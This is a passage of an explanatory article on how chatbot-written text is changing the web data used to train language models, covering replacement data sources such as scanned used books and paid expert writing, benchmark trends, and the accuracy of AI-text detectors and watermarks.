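AI isn't the only cause of the decline. In *Questions Humans Still Ask*, Poleg points out that it began long before ChatGPT, and that a moderators' strike in 2023 and changes to the site's AI policy also affected the figures. Still, the annual total fell by 39% in the six years to 2022 and by 92% in the next three.

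Programmers now take many routine questions to chatbots. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?*, the questions still posted on the programming Q&A site may become more specialised, so the site could lose fewer rare problems than the fall in its total suggests. But someone still has to describe a new programming tool's faults in public before other AI developers' models can learn about them.

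Some human text is also becoming harder to collect. Common Crawl can't reach pages behind logins or on sites that block its crawler, which excludes much of social media. PPC Land reports that Reddit sued Anthropic in June 2025, alleging that it used Reddit content for training without permission, and has considered whether to keep supplying Google with its content. Reddit earned $36 million in one quarter from licensing its archive, compared with $549 million from advertising.

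### What developers collect instead

Printed books are one replacement, because any book printed before 2022 is almost certain to be free of chatbot text. The Chinese technology outlet 钛媒体 described the trade in used books in *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* ("AI companies are buying up old books") in July 2026, drawing on reporting by 404 Media and court files. AI companies order between 1,000 and a million used books at a time through a middleman. Workers cut off the spines, scan the pages and discard the paper. Anthropic spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of books in about a year. In June 2025, an American judge ruled that scanning purchased books for training was fair use but downloading pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over the pirated copies.

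If a book averages 100,000 tokens, two million books contain 0.2 trillion, less than a thousandth of the estimated stock of public text. They are valuable more for what they cover than for their volume. The buyers show no preference for subject or genre, and many of the books are rare cases, such as local histories, works in minority languages and self-published war memoirs. Some may be the last surviving copies, and the scans go into private collections.

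Developers also pay for new material. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them") follows workers at Mercor, a company that says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week. On one project, several hundred people wrote questions a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and detailed criteria for grading other answers. Each task took several hours. Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes journalists doing similar work. Recruiters advertise up to $400 an hour for lawyers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026).

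The grading criteria are an attempt to check work that has no automatic test, such as a financial analysis. They also let a developer order examples of a rare case instead of waiting for them to appear on the web. But this is expensive. If each task takes three hours, 100,000 tasks cost $13.5 million at $45 an hour (the starting rate in one advertisement for copywriters) and $120 million at $400 an hour. The developer also has to know that the rare case exists before ordering examples of it.

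Records of chatbot use can include cases that nobody thought to commission. In another Mercor project, workers rated conversations between a chatbot and what appeared to be real users, many of them practising English in Malaysia and Vietnam. In such a conversation, the user's question and any complaint that the answer didn't work are fresh data, and the rest is model output. The record stays with the company that runs the chatbot, whereas anyone could read and train on a question posted to Stack Overflow.

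### Have current models got worse?

General test scores show no sign of harm to current models. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and its highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI (September 2026). In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, five points above the previous high (Epoch AI, "The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026"). Meanwhile, estimates from Visokay and colleagues imply that the share of pages with AI text rose from about 11% in January 2025 to 24% in August 2026.

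These scores are strong evidence against the prediction that AI text on the web would soon make new models useless. They can't rule out some harm, because over the same period developers made many other changes, such as using more computing power, training models on more checkable problems and buying more expert-written data. If AI text had reduced the best models' gains by one point a year, the index would have risen by 14 points instead of 15, and no one could detect the difference without a comparison model trained on cleaner data. An average over many benchmarks also gives little weight to facts that appear on only a few pages.

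Direct evidence about rare cases is scarce. Training cutoffs are enough to explain why models do poorly on obscure facts from recent months. Researchers could try to isolate the effect of AI text by training identical models on equal amounts of web text from different years, then testing them on rare facts that should appear in every year's text. The comparison would be imperfect because the mix of websites also changes.

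The effect on small languages is even harder to judge. Visokay and colleagues estimate that pages without any English contain less AI text (17%), but they can't reliably measure it in individual languages. A language with few human pages could also have a serious problem even if its percentage is low. High-quality data already seems scarce even in Chinese, which has far more text than most languages. According to 钛媒体, developers in China rely more on machine translation and synthetic text because of this scarcity.

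Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar web pages were in meaning and found that AI pages were 33% more alike than human ones. In months with more AI text, the sampled pages were also more alike overall, with a correlation of 0.47. This doesn't prove that AI text made pages more alike, because much else about the web also changed between 2022 and 2025. The researchers found no significant link between AI text and factual errors or sameness of style. They expect any harm to fall mainly on the first stage of training, which uses web text, because the later stages mostly use newly made data.

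In a small experiment, *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) tuned a model on partly synthetic text and found no loss of accuracy attributable to the synthetic part. But that part hadn't been through repeated rounds of copying, and a result at this scale is weak evidence about the largest models.

### Can developers tell which data are real?

The simplest way to find human-written text is to select it by date. Visokay and colleagues ran Pangram 4, a commercial detector of AI text, on 20,100 pages archived before 2022, and it flagged only two. A developer can therefore treat crawls from before 2022 as almost entirely human-written.

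For newer text, developers need an AI-text detector, and error rates depend heavily on the test. Graphite checked three commercial detectors on whole articles. Each wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed, on average, less than 2% of articles written by three recent models. Open Pangram did much worse on ordinary web pages, wrongly flagging 4.5% of old English-only pages and 28.5% of old bilingual ones.

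The table applies those rates to 10,000 pages of each kind, using the estimated AI shares for August 2026 and assuming that the detector catches 72.5% of AI pages.

| Pages | AI pages removed | Human pages removed | AI share before | AI share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 2,378 | 302 | 33% | 12% |
| Bilingual | 1,465 | 2,274 | 20% | 9% |

Filtering the bilingual pages would remove more human pages than AI pages. In languages other than English, the detector caught only 36% of AI text, so filtering would lower the AI share only from 17% to about 12%, even if the detector never flagged a human page.

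Visokay and colleagues found that the detector's false alarms clustered on particular websites, apparently because it reacted to page templates. A filter could therefore remove nearly everything from one small site, including any rare facts found only there.

Myakala and colleagues screen whole collections instead of single documents. Their method measures the variety of the vocabulary, how quickly the frequency of phrases falls from common to rare, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It combines the three measurements f into one score,

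s = √((f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)),

where μ is their average in older human text and Σ describes how they normally vary together. A high score means that the collection is unusual compared with human text. The developer chooses an acceptable rate of false alarms, such as 5%, and sets the threshold to match.

Synthetic text is difficult to identify reliably. With a simple threshold, false alarms were four times as common as intended, though better calibration brought them close to the target. Legal documents, clinical notes and computer code are repetitive, so they can look synthetic even when people wrote them. Myakala and colleagues also warn that removing more text than is actually synthetic can do harm. They tested only English text, on a small scale.

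A watermark, added as the model writes, makes its text easier to detect. In one common design, a secret rule divides the vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. A human text of 200 words would use the favoured half about 100 times. If a watermarked model uses it 130 times, the chance of a human text doing the same is less than one in 50,000. But if someone rewrites half the words, the expected count falls to 115, which about one human text in 50 would reach by chance. A developer who filtered billions of pages with a threshold of 115 would throw away a lot of human writing.

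Watermarks also work only if the model's maker adds them, and people can remove the watermarking from models they run themselves. Dolezal and colleagues consider watermarks too easy to get around and suggest attaching cryptographic proof of human origin to human work instead. A digital signature can prove who published a page and that nobody has altered it since, but the signer could still have copied the text from a chatbot.
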